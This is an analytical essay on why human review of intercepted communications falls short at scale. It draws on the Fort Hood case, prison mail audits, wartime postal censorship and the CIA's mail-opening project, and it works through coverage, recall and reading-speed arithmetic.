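# The limits of human review in monitoring communications at scale

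## What does reviewing communications involve, and where can it fail?

In communications review, a reviewer reads or listens to other people's messages to decide whether any of them call for action. Wartime censors reviewed letters. Prison staff review inmates' mail and telephone calls, intelligence agencies review intercepted email, law firms review the files a client must hand over in a lawsuit, and AI developers review people's conversations with chatbots. In most of these settings, the institution collects far more than its reviewers can read, and nearly all of it interests only the writer and the recipient.

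### The five stages

In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on Britain's bulk interception of communications. Its judgment, *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, divides the process into four stages. An agency intercepts and stores communications, runs mostly automated searches over them, has an analyst examine the results, and then uses or shares what the analyst found. The court held that the intrusion on privacy increases as the process advances. Reading a message and judging it go wrong in different ways, so when tracing failures it helps to split the analyst's stage in two. The five stages are then collection, selection, reading, judgement and escalation (passing a message to someone who can investigate or act).

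A single message can illustrate all five. On December 17, 2008, Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, filled in a contact form on the website of Anwar al-Aulaqi, a radical cleric in Yemen whom the FBI was investigating. Hasan asked whether Muslim soldiers who died attacking fellow US troops would count as martyrs. Less than eleven months later, he shot and killed thirteen people at Fort Hood, Texas. The Webster Commission, an independent inquiry under a former FBI director, reconstructed what the FBI had done with the message before the attack.

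**Collection.** The website forwarded Hasan's text to al-Aulaqi as an email, and the FBI acquired it. At this stage an institution misses everything that travels by another route, and careful reading later cannot make up for the loss. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Prisons’ Monitoring of Mail for High-Risk Inmates* (2006) reports that none of the ten federal prisons inspectors visited could record conversations in its large visiting rooms.

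**Selection.** Hasan's message reached a reviewer because it was addressed to Al-Aulaqi, who was in effect on a watch list, a list of people or addresses whose messages an institution selects for review. The same words sent to an unwatched cleric would probably have gone unread. Other institutions select by search term, which misses messages that use different words. The Webster Commission described a 1985 experiment in which lawyers and other professionals searched 40,000 documents for those about a train accident. They believed they had found more than 75 percent of the relevant documents, but they had found about 20 percent. Many of the documents called the accident an "event", a "situation" or a "difficulty".

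**Reading.** An FBI analyst in San Diego read the message and took it to the agent in charge of the review. When this stage fails, it is usually because the reader's attention has lapsed. *How many words do we read per minute* (Brysbaert, 2024) describes an experiment that interrupted readers between sentences to ask what they had been thinking about. They reported unrelated thoughts at 36 percent of interruptions with easy texts and 42 percent with difficult ones, and they were less likely to answer a question about the sentence correctly when their minds had wandered. These lapses don't appear in a log of completed reviews. At worst, they lead to perfunctory checking, where someone records a review as done although it was too quick or shallow to detect anything.

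**Judgement.** The agent correctly marked the message a "Product of Interest". Two weeks later Hasan wrote to al-Aulaqi again, this time about Iran and Muslim unity, and the agent marked that message "Not a Product of Interest". Reviewers miss messages whose importance depends on something outside the text, and they also miss some whose importance is plain from the text. According to the Commission's summary of the research, trained reviewers making yes-or-no decisions of this kind identify only about 75 percent of the relevant documents.

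**Escalation.** The agent asked military investigators on the task force whether Hasan was a serviceman. A first database search found nobody. A later one found an officer of that name, but the investigator misread "Comm Officer", short for commissioned officer, as communications officer. The agent worried that a communications officer might see the FBI's intelligence reports and learn of the investigation, so he circulated no report and instead sent a request for follow-up to FBI headquarters and the Washington field office. The Washington office assessed Hasan five months later and concluded that he was not involved in terrorism. The San Diego office told Washington that the assessment was inadequate, but neither office took further action.

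So the message got through four stages and stopped at the fifth. Losses compound from one stage to the next. If each of the five stages passes on nine in ten of the messages that matter, only about 59 in 100 reach someone who acts on them.

### Coverage, recall, precision and base rate

Suppose a prison collects 10,000 letters in a month and 20 of them help to plan a crime. The base rate is the share of all messages that matter, here 0.2 percent. Staff read 5,000 letters picked at random. Coverage, the share of collected messages that a person has reviewed, is 50 percent, and staff will read about ten of the 20 letters that matter. If they recognise seven of those ten and wrongly flag one in every hundred harmless letters they read, they will flag about 57 letters in total. Recall is the share of the messages that matter which the review finds, here seven of 20, or 35 percent. Precision is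 the share of flagged messages that matter, here seven of 57, or about 12 percent.

The same staff, with the same skill, could follow other policies:

| Policy | Coverage | Letters flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read half, at random | 50% | 57 | 35% | 12% |
| Read everything | 100% | 114 | 70% | 12% |
| Flag everything, unread | 0% | 10,000 | 100% | 0.2% |

Reading everything doubles recall but still leaves six of the twenty important letters in the pile marked harmless. When selection is random, recall equals coverage multiplied by the share of important messages that reviewers recognise when they see them. Recall can therefore never exceed that share. Better triage (the sorting that decides which messages people read first or at all) can raise recall while coverage is partial, because reviewers then read more of the important letters. At full coverage they already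 read every letter, so only better recognition helps.

Flagging every letter unread gets perfect recall but is useless, because whoever receives the flags still has to review every letter. A reviewer who flags nothing classifies about 99.8 percent of these letters correctly. The textbook section *Evaluation of unranked retrieval sets* (2008) rejects overall accuracy as a measure for this reason, noting that normally more than 99.9 percent of documents are irrelevant to a given search. It also observes that intelligence analysts, unlike people searching the web, will accept fairly low precision to get high recall.

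Investigators may have to tolerate many false alarms, because precision falls with the base rate. If only two of the 10,000 letters matter, the same staff, reading everything with the same skill, will flag about 101, of which one or two will be genuine. Investigators will then open around a hundred cases for every one or two plots, and may well begin to take flags less seriously.

### How many hours a million messages take

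At 60 messages an hour, reading one million messages takes about 16,700 hours. A full-time employee has roughly 1,700 productive hours a year. (UKRO's *Horizon Europe Novelties*, a guide to European research funding, gives the official conversion as 215 eight-hour days, or 1,720 hours.) Reading a million messages would therefore occupy about ten full-time employees for a year, with no allowance for second opinions. When messages arrive faster than the staff can read them, the institution builds up a backlog of collected messages awaiting review.

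Sixty an hour is probably realistic for short messages and optimistic for anything longer. In *Where the Money Goes* (2012), a study of document review in lawsuits, Nicholas Pace and Laura Zakaras of RAND, a US research institute, found that the highest rate claimed for unaided review was about 100 documents an hour, or 36 seconds each. A trained speed reader skims about 1,000 words a minute and understands around half of them. Even that reader could skim at most 600 words in 36 seconds, which would leave no time to make a decision.

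Measured review rates are much lower. The Webster Commission cited a 2008 research exercise in which volunteers, mostly law students, judged about 21.5 documents an hour. At that rate, a million documents would take 46,500 hours, or about 27 years of full-time work for one reader. The two San Diego reviewers had an average of 65 to 70 documents to review per working day, and as many as 132 in some periods. The agent spent about three hours a day on the task. When he read all of an average day's documents, as he sometimes did, he reviewed about 22 an hour, almost the same rate as the volunteers.

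Length accounts for much of the difference. Brysbaert pooled 190 studies and estimated that people silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, well below the 300 that textbooks often give. At that speed, a reviewer who has one minute per message can read 238 words, with no time left to think about them. A million letters of 500 words each would take about 35,000 hours just to read, more than twenty reader-years. Difficulty also matters. In one experiment that Brysbaert describes, people read easy texts at 262 words a minute and hard ones at 182, so the hard ones took 44 percent longer. Recorded speech is slower still, with audiobook narrators speaking at 140 to 180 words a minute. Listeners can speed up the playback, but comprehension suffers.

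Review of messages in a foreign language can stop until a translator is free. The FBI was supposed to translate the correspondence of the most tightly restricted federal inmates within 60 days, but staff in at least three prisons told the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General that Arabic letters took 6 to 18 months.

Estimates based on reading speed also leave out the time needed to establish context. Hasan's first message ran to fewer than 200 words and would take an average reader under a minute, but working out who had written it took at least four people three weeks. Allowing a minute per message is enough only for messages that turn out to need no follow-up.

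### Four limits

Failures of review have different causes and need different remedies. They tend to look alike from outside, though, because in each case the institution had the message and the harm happened anyway.

The simplest way review can fail is that reviewers have too few hours to get through the material. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's 2005 audit, *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Translation Program Follow-Up*, gives the FBI's own count of unreviewed recordings in counterterrorism cases, which was 4,086 hours as of April 2004. Playing them at normal speed would take one person 2.4 years of working time. The true need is uncertain because the FBI's systems could not filter out unintelligible audio and modem tones. Some of those hours may have held nothing to review, but more listeners would have shortened the queue either way.

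Adding staff helps much less with missed signals, where a reviewer reads a message but does not see what it means. At three of the prisons that the inspectors visited in 2006, some of the people monitoring mail were on three-month rotations. They did not know the inmates on the watch list, or what would count as a code or an odd phrase in those inmates' letters. With another hour a day, such a reviewer would mostly read more letters without understanding them. Training and longer postings are more likely to fix this.

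Some messages matter only in combination. A reviewer who saw only Hasan's question about Iran could reasonably have let it go, but it meant more coming from a man who had just asked about soldiers killing soldiers. The San Diego agent came upon this second message while checking whether al-Aulaqi had answered the first, and the Webster Commission noted that he found it only because he had searched by participant. A full-text search would have missed it. When messages are not already linked, review can fail because reviewers must rely on memory, filing and search tools to connect them.

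Finally, a correct flag may not lead to action. In June 2025 OpenAI's abuse detection flagged a ChatGPT account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* (2026). The company banned the account and considered telling the Canadian police, but decided that the case did not meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. In February 2026 the account's owner became the suspect in the killing of eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia: her mother and stepbrother at the family home, then six others in an attack on a nearby school. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reported on lawsuits alleging that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this. Whether or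 not the threshold or the people applying it were at fault, more reviewers would have made little difference, because the review had already found the account.

In the Fort Hood case, investigators in San Diego reviewed all sixteen messages that Hasan sent to al-Aulaqi, so coverage of that correspondence was complete.

### How much coverage is enough

What a review involves, and where it can fail, depends on its purpose. A censor who wants to keep a convoy's sailing date from leaving the country has to stop any letter that reveals it. Any unread letter could leak the date, so the censor has to read nearly all of them before they are delivered.

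Finding a suspect is easier than catching any particular message, because one message can be enough. If reviewers read a random tenth of the mail and recognise 70 percent of the incriminating letters they see, they catch only 7 percent of such letters. But a writer who sends sixteen of them has about a 69 percent chance of having at least one caught, if the chance of catching each letter is independent of the others. It rarely will be, because a reader who cannot follow a writer's code in one letter will probably not follow it in the next. Watch lists raise the odds of catching people already under suspicion. Random reading covers everyone else, including, in prisons, inmates who send and receive mail for prisoners on the list.

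A government can measure opinion by reading a tiny fraction of the letters people send. To estimate what share of letters complain about food prices, it can read 1,000 at random and be within about three percentage points 95% of the time, whether there are a hundred thousand letters or ten million. At 60 letters an hour, this takes about 17 hours. The estimate describes only what people write in letters, and writers who expect a censor may leave out their real opinions.

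Deterrence depends on what share of messages writers think reviewers read, which may be far higher than the actual share as long as writers cannot tell which messages are read. Deterrence can also push writers to unmonitored channels. Staff at the federal prisons told the inspectors that inmates knew mail and telephones were monitored but visiting rooms were not recorded, and that they asked their families and friends to come in person.

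## How did wartime censors handle more mail than they could read?

The British, French and American censors of the two world wars left a great deal of mail unread, even though a censor guarding a secret such as a convoy's sailing date should in principle read everything. They gave much of the reading to army officers who had other work to do, and they restricted what people could write so that letters took less time to check.

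### The examiner's table

During the Second World War, Britain's Postal and Telegraph Censorship department checked letters entering, leaving or passing through the country. *Censorship* (Irving, 2024) describes the routine from the department's staff handbook. Staff first drew a sample of letters from the mail, and the rest went unreviewed. Examiners received the sample in bundles of twelve. They checked the address on each letter, opened the envelope, looked for hidden writing and read the letter. Harmless letters went on to delivery. If a letter contained anything of security or intelligence value, the examiner handed it to a Duty Assistant Censor, who decided whether it broke the regulations and whether cutting out a passage would make it safe. This censor could also "condemn" the letter, which stopped its delivery, or send it to the security services.

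An examiner only had to notice that a letter might matter, and a senior censor made the harder judgement. This arrangement is good at correcting false alarms, but it can't catch missed letters because the senior censor saw only what the examiners had picked out.

The regulations covered troop movements, shipping, arms production and the location of factories, and they also let examiners stop anything that might harm British prestige or Allied morale. A new recruit could quickly learn to spot the name of a ship, but two examiners could easily disagree about whether a complaint about the bombing would harm morale.

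The address check relied on information that the examiners did not have themselves. A records branch, working with the security services, gave them a watch list, which held 1,681 names in April 1941. In the previous war, the British intelligence officer C. E. Dansey had explained to the Americans why censors needed such information. In a lecture quoted in the Military Postal History Society's *M. I. 10*, Dansey said that unless intelligence staff give the censor information, "he does not know what to look for".

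Censors also made work for each other. In late 1944, one flagged a telegram from London to Basel as a possible coded message about a German town behind Allied lines. According to Irving, another censor had altered the wording and accidentally arranged the vowels in a mathematical pattern.

### How much of the mail did they open?

According to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, the British department grew from 1,479 staff in October 1939 to 10,443 by June 1941. Nearly two-thirds of the staff in June 1941 were women, and salaries came to about £2.2 million a year (Hansard, 1941). Hansard (1943) gives a figure of 7,228 examiners in Great Britain alone, and Hansard (1944) gives a total staff of 11,768 at home and overseas. Neither Irving nor the ministers who gave these figures said what share of the mail the staff opened.

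According to ministers, censorship in October 1939 normally delayed a letter by nine hours and never by more than 36. A service that reads only a sample of the mail can meet such limits at almost any volume, because it can let through the letters it has no time to read.

In the First World War, the American army's Base Censor's Office in Paris had a rule of forwarding nearly all mail within 24 hours, according to its report of January 1919, which survives as the Military Postal History Society's *Operations of Base Censor's Office*. In September 1918 the staff struggled to handle the mail physically, "to say nothing of subjecting it to any adequate censorship". The office still saw little ground for complaints about delay, so the staff presumably read less of the mail. The office did not have enough staff until November 14, three days after the armistice.

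The American figures for the Second World War are better, though they are hard to reconcile. The US Office of Censorship had 14,462 employees at its peak in February 1943. Drawing on the office's official report of 1945, McDaniel (1972) finds in *The war on words* that postal censorship employed more than 10,000 people at its height and that over a million letters a day passed through their stations. The censors did not read every letter, and the share they read was apparently still secret in 1972.

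SOFREP's *The War Department's Military Intelligence Division (MID) Censorship School* reports that the office's staff were reading a million pieces of civilian mail a week in March 1942. If the volume was already close to its later level, they read roughly one letter in seven. Other evidence suggests they read a larger share. According to a September 1942 newspaper report in the collection of the National Library of New Zealand, examiners at the New York station alone went through about 400,000 pieces a day, although that may include letters for which they checked only the envelope. Frieda Feller, an examiner in New York, recalled in Seton Hall University's *The life of a deputy assistant censor* (2017) that she and her colleagues read every letter that came in, which may well have been true of the letters that reached her table.

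Reading time alone does not seem to explain why coverage was partial. At a minute each, a million letters take about 16,700 hours to read, which is less than two hours of work for each of 10,000 people. But many of the 10,000 were probably not examiners, and the mail came in more than a hundred languages. Examiners also had to open the letters, test some of them for hidden writing, copy useful passages for other agencies, cut passages out with razor blades, and reseal the envelopes. A minute per letter evidently leaves out most of the work, though it is unclear which of these tasks took the most time.

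Censors therefore relied heavily on selecting which mail to read. Before opening anything, American staff checked the sender's and recipient's addresses against their own watch list, which at times held up to 100,000 names. Mail to or from certain cities, such as Lisbon, was almost certain to be read, whoever had sent it. In the Auckland Star's *Less in Volume* (1945), New Zealand's controller of censorship explained that examiners of domestic mail had less work by then, partly because the authorities had learned who the troublesome correspondents were.

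Censors who relied on known names could miss people nobody yet suspected. At one American internment camp for Germans, as Prologue Magazine recounts, an inspector opened only letters addressed to four of the detainees and letters written by another four. His superiors thought this inadequate and told him to read as much as he could and to sample every detainee's mail.

### Officers reading their own men's letters

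By 1917 British soldiers were sending home between one and two million letters and postcards a day, according to *War Letters* (Hanna, 2014). The army had no central staff that could read that many, so it made the soldiers' own officers read them. Apfelbaum's *Censoring Soldiers' Letters*, which reprints a 1915 magazine article, describes the procedure. A battalion's commanding officer was responsible for every letter his men wrote. He could not read them all, so he delegated the job to company or platoon commanders, who signed each letter and its envelope. A clerk then sealed the envelope and added a stamp whose number identified the unit. Officers often censored their own letters.

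An officer knew where his unit was and where it might go next, so he could recognise a hint that would mean nothing to an examiner in a distant office. But he also had a platoon to run, and his signature on a letter didn't show whether he had read it.

The American army had copied the British system, and its Base Censor's Office added surprise inspections to check the officers' work. The office intercepted sacks of mail that officers had already passed and read the letters again. Captain Burton Adams, the Base Censor, concluded in the 1919 report that "in the main" the officers had done the job well and conscientiously. That is the best evidence there is of how carefully they read, but Adams gave no error rate and was judging a system that he ran. He also admitted that the office had neglected its re-reading during the summer of 1918 for lack of staff. Many new units were then arriving in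 France without proper instruction in censorship, so the inspections lapsed when the officers most needed checking.

Adams wrote that the average regimental officer had more than enough to do and often felt that he would "take any method to escape" the duty of censoring mail. Some officers escaped it by having their men send all their mail in special envelopes that only the Base Censor could open. The Base Censor's office caught enough flagrant cases to discourage others, but it let many more go because it could not prove them.

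Frederick Corfield, a British captain, relied on a fellow officer to pass his letters without reading them closely. When the friend died, Corfield wondered in a letter to his wife how he would send it. Censorship had not obviously improved by the Second World War. In PBS's *Censorship!*, the postal historian Myron Fox says that American units considered censoring unimportant and often gave the job to the chaplain or the dentist. Other censors took too much interest in the letters. According to a wartime item in TIME, the War Department had to order censors to stop adding friendly postscripts to soldiers' letters, and a few had even enclosed money for the family.

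Soldiers disliked the system whether or not their officers read carefully. Adams found that men clearly objected to censorship by their own officers, who sometimes joked about the letters among themselves, but had no serious objection to censorship by strangers. He thought full-time censors working behind the lines would be more thorough and less resented, but it was difficult to find enough of them.

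### Making mail quicker to check

Sampling is one procedural workaround, a change of rule or routine that helps an institution cope with volume. Looking for fewer things seems to help much less. In January 1944 a member of Parliament asked how many censorship staff could go if the department confined itself to spying, sabotage, information useful to the enemy and a few economic matters. Brendan Bracken, the Minister of Information, replied that this would not significantly reduce the staff. His answer makes sense, because an examiner with a short list of forbidden subjects still has to open each letter and read it to the end. To save a lot of work, the censor has to change the letters themselves by placing restrictions on the people who write them.

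From March 1915, a British soldier could seal a letter in a green envelope after signing a statement on his honour that it dealt only with private and family matters. His officers did not read it, which spared them some work and let him write to his wife without his lieutenant reading the letter. Censors at the base could open the envelope, though the 1915 article reports that they seldom did. Any mention of military matters could bring a court martial, and People's Collection Wales describes the random opening of some envelopes at headquarters as a deterrent.

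The weakness of the envelope system was that the army had to trust the writer. George Ormsby, a soldier, complained that other men used the envelopes to write home about how their officers treated them, and that the army had partly withdrawn the privilege as a result. The American version was blue. The Base Censor found relatively few forbidden letters in the blue envelopes, but enough that the office tried to examine as many as possible. One engineer unit with access to a printing press made its own envelopes, but the scheme collapsed because the sergeant in charge had printed his signature and his correspondent's name on a few of them.

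A field postcard restricted the sender far more than a letter did. British soldiers chose from printed sentences such as "I am quite well" and "I am being sent down to the base", and crossed out the ones that did not apply. The card carried a warning that the army would destroy it if the sender added anything else. Censors could therefore check a card by looking for extra writing, without interpreting the message. A 300-word letter takes about 76 seconds to read at average speed, so a reviewer working without pauses can read 47 an hour. If checking a card takes three seconds, the same person can check 1,200 an hour.

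Fixed wording also protects against mistakes by tired or unskilled censors. A letter can reveal a troop movement in many ways, some of which a censor will miss, whereas a printed card leaves no space to describe the movement. Two people could still agree in advance on a private meaning for a certain sentence, but they could not convey much that way.

Telegrams worked on the same principle. American servicemen and their families could exchange messages by choosing from about 150 numbered stock phrases. Number 85 was "Son born" and number 86 was "Daughter born". The most popular was number 1, "Letter received. Many thanks." Choosing one phrase out of 150 conveys about as much information as answering seven yes-or-no questions. The low price was a large part of the appeal, and people could still write letters instead.

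The methods behind these savings limited what writers could say. A family that sent number 73, "Are you all right? Worried about you", could not explain why it was worried. Hanna reports that soldiers despised the field postcards as impersonal and almost completely uninformative. The Austro-Hungarian army distributed more than 800 million service postcards, and the version it used in the last two years of the war carried a single sentence, "I am well", in nine languages, with no alternative for a soldier who was not.

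Censors could also ban whole kinds of content. The US Office of Censorship banned chess games, students' grades and knitting instructions from international mail because any of them might conceal a message. In August 1943 American and British officials banned cabled flower orders between the United States and Europe, fearing that the type or number of flowers could serve as a code. International telephone callers had to speak English, French, Spanish or Portuguese, and could use the last three only when a translator was available.

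An expert could need an hour to find out whether a list of chess moves records a real game. If such lists are banned from the mail, an examiner with a week's training can stop the letter on sight, though nearly everyone whose letter she stops will be an innocent chess player. Censors had no such rule for telling spies from children who played at secret writing, and FBI agents had to explain the law to the parents of ten-year-olds.

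Fox says that American soldiers' letters in Polish or Italian usually went undelivered because the typical censor could not read them. The army often did not tell the writers. One researcher found more than 500 confiscated letters in the US National Archives, and some men had apparently kept writing the same forbidden kind of letter because they never learned that the earlier ones had been stopped.

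### Measuring morale from a small sample

French soldiers and civilians exchanged at least eight million letters a day in the First World War. From 1916 the French army's postal control read a small sample of the soldiers' mail. Its readers worked far enough behind the lines that they did not know the writers. Loez (2010), in *Pour en finir avec le « moral » des combattants*, puts the sample at between a fortieth and an eightieth of a unit's letters, taken about once a month. One of the postal control's main purposes was to tell commanders how their men felt. The readers used detailed lists of signs, such as confidence in victory or hostility to the army, and rated each regiment's morale on a five-step scale from "very good" to "bad".

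Reading only part of the mail works well for gauging morale and public opinion, provided that the letters censors read resemble the rest. In April 1916, the German army set up monitoring stations to report on morale, according to German History in Documents and Images. Britain's censors compiled regular reports on public opinion from December 1939.

Loez doubts that the French method measured anything so definite. His best evidence comes from the readers themselves. One wrote in October 1916 that nine-tenths of the letters did not mention the war, because the men were asking about the grape harvest and the farm. Another read the mail of the 109th infantry regiment after an "incident" during the mutinies of 1917. Of every thousand letters, 200 mentioned it, but barely thirty gave an opinion. The reader thought fear of the censor had kept the other men quiet, and warned that morale might be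 worse than the letters suggested.

Even if the thirty opinions had come from a random selection of men, a percentage based on them could be off by about 18 points in either direction. But they came only from men who were willing to criticise or praise the army in letters that it might open. Reading more letters would have narrowed the margin of error without removing this bias. Loez also argues that a regiment has no single "morale" to measure, since men who accepted the losses and men who called the war butchery do not average out to a moderate view.

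His argument is persuasive against the five-step ratings but weaker against a cruder use of the same letters, to detect incidents. If one letter in five mentions an incident, twenty letters picked at random will include at least one mention about 99 times in 100. A general who read the reports might have misjudged what the 109th thought, but he would almost certainly have known that something had happened there.

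### What did censorship catch?

The clearest successes involved someone the censors already had a reason to watch. In February 1942 American censors intercepted a letter from New York to a suspicious address in Spain and found a hidden message in it. They watched the writer's mail for two months and found a hidden message in every letter. The names on the envelopes were false, so the FBI compared the handwriting with baggage declarations by passengers arriving from Portugal. The handwriting matched that of Ernest Lehmitz, who ran a boarding house for sailors on Staten Island. He went to prison for thirty years.

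Velvalee Dickinson, a New York doll dealer, sent letters about broken dolls to Buenos Aires. The letters appeared to describe warships under repair. The investigation began by luck, when the Argentine post office returned a wrongly addressed letter to a woman in Seattle whose name and address Dickinson had used as the sender's. The woman took the letter to the FBI. Once censors knew to check all mail to the Buenos Aires address, they intercepted more letters, but the first lead came from a member of the public. The court convicted Dickinson of evading censorship, since prosecutors apparently had no proof that she had been in contact with an enemy.

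Examiners also discovered some things by reading alone. One letter advised a Swedish firm to dip a shipment of steel drills in acid, which no watch list or rule about forbidden subjects would have flagged. The examiner thought the advice was odd and recommended an investigation, which found that the drills were hollow and full of smuggled industrial diamonds.

In the First World War, the Base Censor's Office detected relatively few attempts to inform the enemy and many attempts by soldiers to tell their families where they were. In a French sample from 1917 that Hanna cites, censors at Amiens reviewed almost 23,000 letters and destroyed 156. All but seven of those were picture postcards, which often showed places near the front. Apart from the postcards, the censors stopped about one letter in 3,300. These figures don't show how many others they should have stopped.

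Some sensitive information certainly got past the censors. Paul Pireaud, a French artilleryman at Verdun, sent his wife a hand-drawn map of his battery's exact position. Soldiers of several armies avoided the censor by posting letters while on leave. According to the official history of the section responsible, US censorship of telegrams and calls across the Mexican border was "never very effective" because it left so many crossing points uncovered.

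Deterrence may have mattered more than interception, but nobody can count the sentences people chose not to write. There is good evidence that people held back. Herbert Oates, a British soldier, told his wife that he could not put much in his letters because someone had to read them first, and he wrote mostly about the weather, the food and the trenches. In the Second World War, Britain's censors stamped every letter they handled. They did this out of respect for personal liberty, but the stamps also reminded people that censors were reading their mail.

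The Office of Censorship went much further in its 1945 report, calling its protection of merchant shipping "wholly successful" on the grounds that nobody had reported the loss of a ship through intercepted communications. McDaniel notes that the office worded this cautiously and would have been reluctant to blame losses on its own failures. The lack of such reports is also weak evidence, because survivors of a submarine attack do not normally learn how the submarine found them. Outside historians have had little chance to check the claim because, according to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*, most of the office's intelligence records are sealed and nobody may examine them without the president's permission.

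## What did secret mail opening find in peacetime?

During the world wars, people knew that censors might read their letters. In peacetime, the CIA and East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, opened mail secretly, although both countries' laws protected it. Each letter had to look untouched afterwards and arrive roughly on time.

### The CIA's New York project

The CIA's largest mail project, HTLINGUAL, covered letters between the United States and the Soviet Union that passed through New York. It began with a 1952 plan to copy the names and addresses from envelopes. Postal officials agreed on condition that nobody opened the mail. *Domestic CIA and FBI Mail Opening Programs* (1976), a report by Senator Frank Church's US Senate committee, describes how agents ignored this condition by taking a few letters away, opening them overnight and putting them back the next day.

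In November 1955 James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence, proposed doing this on a larger scale. According to the CIA historian David Robarge, in *US Intelligence, Domestic Surveillance, and the Time of Troubles* (2024), Angleton wanted to examine all the Soviet mail going through New York and open about 2 percent of it, or about 400 letters a month. That would mean a total of 20,000 letters a month, but the average over the life of the project was about 118,000. By 1958 agents were opening more letters than Angleton had proposed, but over the whole project they opened less than 1 percent of the mail.

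The Senate committee gave totals for all twenty years. *The CIA's Mail Intercepts* (1975), a chapter of the report by a presidential commission under Vice President Nelson Rockefeller, gave figures for the last full year.

| | Whole project | Last full year |
|---|---|---|
| Letters available | 28,322,796 | about 4,350,000 |
| Envelopes photographed | 2,705,706 | about 33,000 |
| Letters opened | 215,820 | about 8,700 |
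| Share opened | 0.8% | 0.2% |

From 1956 the agents worked in a secure room at LaGuardia Airport, and later at what is now Kennedy Airport. A postal clerk brought them 5,000 to 15,000 items a day. A team of about four photographed as many envelopes as they could and chose 35 to 75 letters to open. Until 1969 they carried these in their pockets or an attaché case to an office in Manhattan, where they opened each letter in five to fifteen seconds by softening the glue with steam from a kettle and lifting the flap with a narrow stick. The CIA tried a steam oven that held about a hundred letters, but the agents soon went back to the kettle. They returned the letters to the airport the next morning and sent photographs to headquarters, where two to six analysts translated or summarised them.

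The reading was manageable. In 1967, the busiest year, agents opened 23,617 letters, which would have given six analysts about 16 each per working day. It was much harder to pick 50 or so promising letters out of 10,000 by looking at the envelopes.

### Selection by list and by taste

The agents opened a letter either because the sender or recipient was on a watch list or because they thought the envelope looked interesting.

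The watch list had ten to twenty names in the mid-1950s. A 1957 memorandum suggested limiting it to people with some connection to intelligence work, such as suspected Soviet agents and defectors the CIA had resettled. By the end, the list had about 600 names. At various times it included the writers Edward Albee and John Steinbeck, the Federation of American Scientists, a Quaker peace organisation and a member of the Rockefeller family. The FBI contributed 286 names between 1958 and 1973, many of them opponents of the Vietnam War.

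Agents chose the rest of the mail according to their own interests. One testified that he had memorised the watch list but received no other instruction about what to select. He liked letters to and from Central and South America, which the post office had sent to the room by mistake, and he tried to include a few from academics and travel agencies.

According to a CIA memorandum quoted by the Senate committee, agents chose about 75 percent of the opened letters themselves, and the other 25 percent came from the watch list. The Rockefeller Commission reports that in the last full year the watch list accounted for about 5,000 of the 8,700 letters opened, or 57 percent. Both could be right, because the list had grown enormously and the Senate committee found some evidence that the agents' share fell in the later years.

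When the agents made their own choices, they went by taste, though CIA documents call these choices "random". Analysts therefore couldn't use the letters they picked to estimate how much of the Soviet mail contained anything useful, as they could have with a statistically random sample. Someone who knew what headquarters was looking for would probably have found more letters that were useful. The CIA's Inspector General, whose staff reviewed the project in 1961, thought the people choosing the mail should have some understanding of what headquarters needed. The Office of Security, which employed them, disagreed and saw no reason to train them.

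The Office of Security had a point, because a watch list only finds people already under suspicion. According to a memorandum of August 1961, a very large percentage of the names on the list had come from letters that agents had picked for themselves. But these were only more names to watch, and the chance of catching an unknown spy was small. If agents had picked letters at random, at the project's average rate, a spy who was not on the list and wrote once a month for four years would have had about a 31 percent chance of having at least one letter opened. If that letter contained secret writing, an analyst reading a photograph of it would probably have seen nothing unusual, and the project's laboratory could test only a small portion of the opened letters.

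The agents also followed their own tastes in opening politicians' mail. In August 1971 they opened a letter from Frank Church, who later led the Senate's investigation. A worried official suggested that the CIA stop collecting such letters and remove those already in its files. Instead the CIA barred politicians from the watch list, left the opening of their mail "entirely to chance", and kept the copies in a separate file in a safe.

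### How the CIA and the FBI rated it

Angleton's staff had argued in 1955 that foreign spies probably used the American mail because they knew the government did not monitor it. In 1973, Angleton defended the project to the CIA's new director, James Schlesinger, saying it was often the only way to discover that Soviet exchange students were still in contact with Americans. He also said that 18 years of records helped analysts look up Soviet individuals and institutions and follow trends. By this argument, a letter could be useful even if it contained no secrets, because it showed who was writing to whom. Angleton later testified that the project probably gave counterintelligence its most important overview of Soviet intelligence activities.

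Few of his colleagues were as enthusiastic. The 1961 review found that the Soviet division, the project's largest user within the CIA, had turned few of the leads into operations and gained no tangible operational benefit. A second review, in 1969, called the useful foreign intelligence "meager". Howard Osborn, who ran the Office of Security from 1964 to 1974, testified that the product was "worthless" to his office. Richard Helms, who had approved the project's expansion and later became director of the CIA, said only that he thought the agency got useful information from it "from time to time".

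Several CIA officials believed that the FBI benefited more. The FBI received copies of over 57,000 letters, about a quarter of the total, and in most years from 1958 it received more than any single part of the CIA. But a senior FBI official told the Senate committee that much of this material was worthless and that the FBI had not identified a single "illegal", a foreign agent operating without diplomatic cover, through the project. He added that any benefit had to be judged in light of the fact that the FBI got the material for free, which suggests that the FBI might not have paid for it.

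The evidence of success is better for a narrower purpose, the study of secret writing and Soviet censorship techniques. All the CIA's components seemed to agree that the project was useful for this. An agency can learn how foreign censors open and reseal envelopes from a modest number of letters, without having to find any particular one. This kind of study was the main aim of a smaller project in San Francisco, which ran for a few weeks at a time between 1969 and 1971. CIA records describe it as highly successful. In New Orleans in 1957, agents opened about 200 letters in three weeks, learned nothing of substance and stopped.

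The critics have the stronger case on leads, because some of them had received the material and tried to use it. Their verdict is not final, though, because the 1961 review did not cover Angleton's staff and the 1969 review covered only his staff. The Rockefeller Commission's investigators also looked at some of the material and found it hard to judge without knowing a great deal about the related cases.

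The CIA had made it almost impossible to find out what the project was worth. The project's costs were spread over several ordinary budgets, and nobody had added them up. No single officer was in charge. The analysts got an occasional "chance comment" from the people who received their summaries, but no regular account of what had been useful. Offices kept separate indexes, so a routine check on a name could miss a letter that the CIA already had. Because the project was secret, some offices that might have wanted the letters and acted on them did not know it existed.

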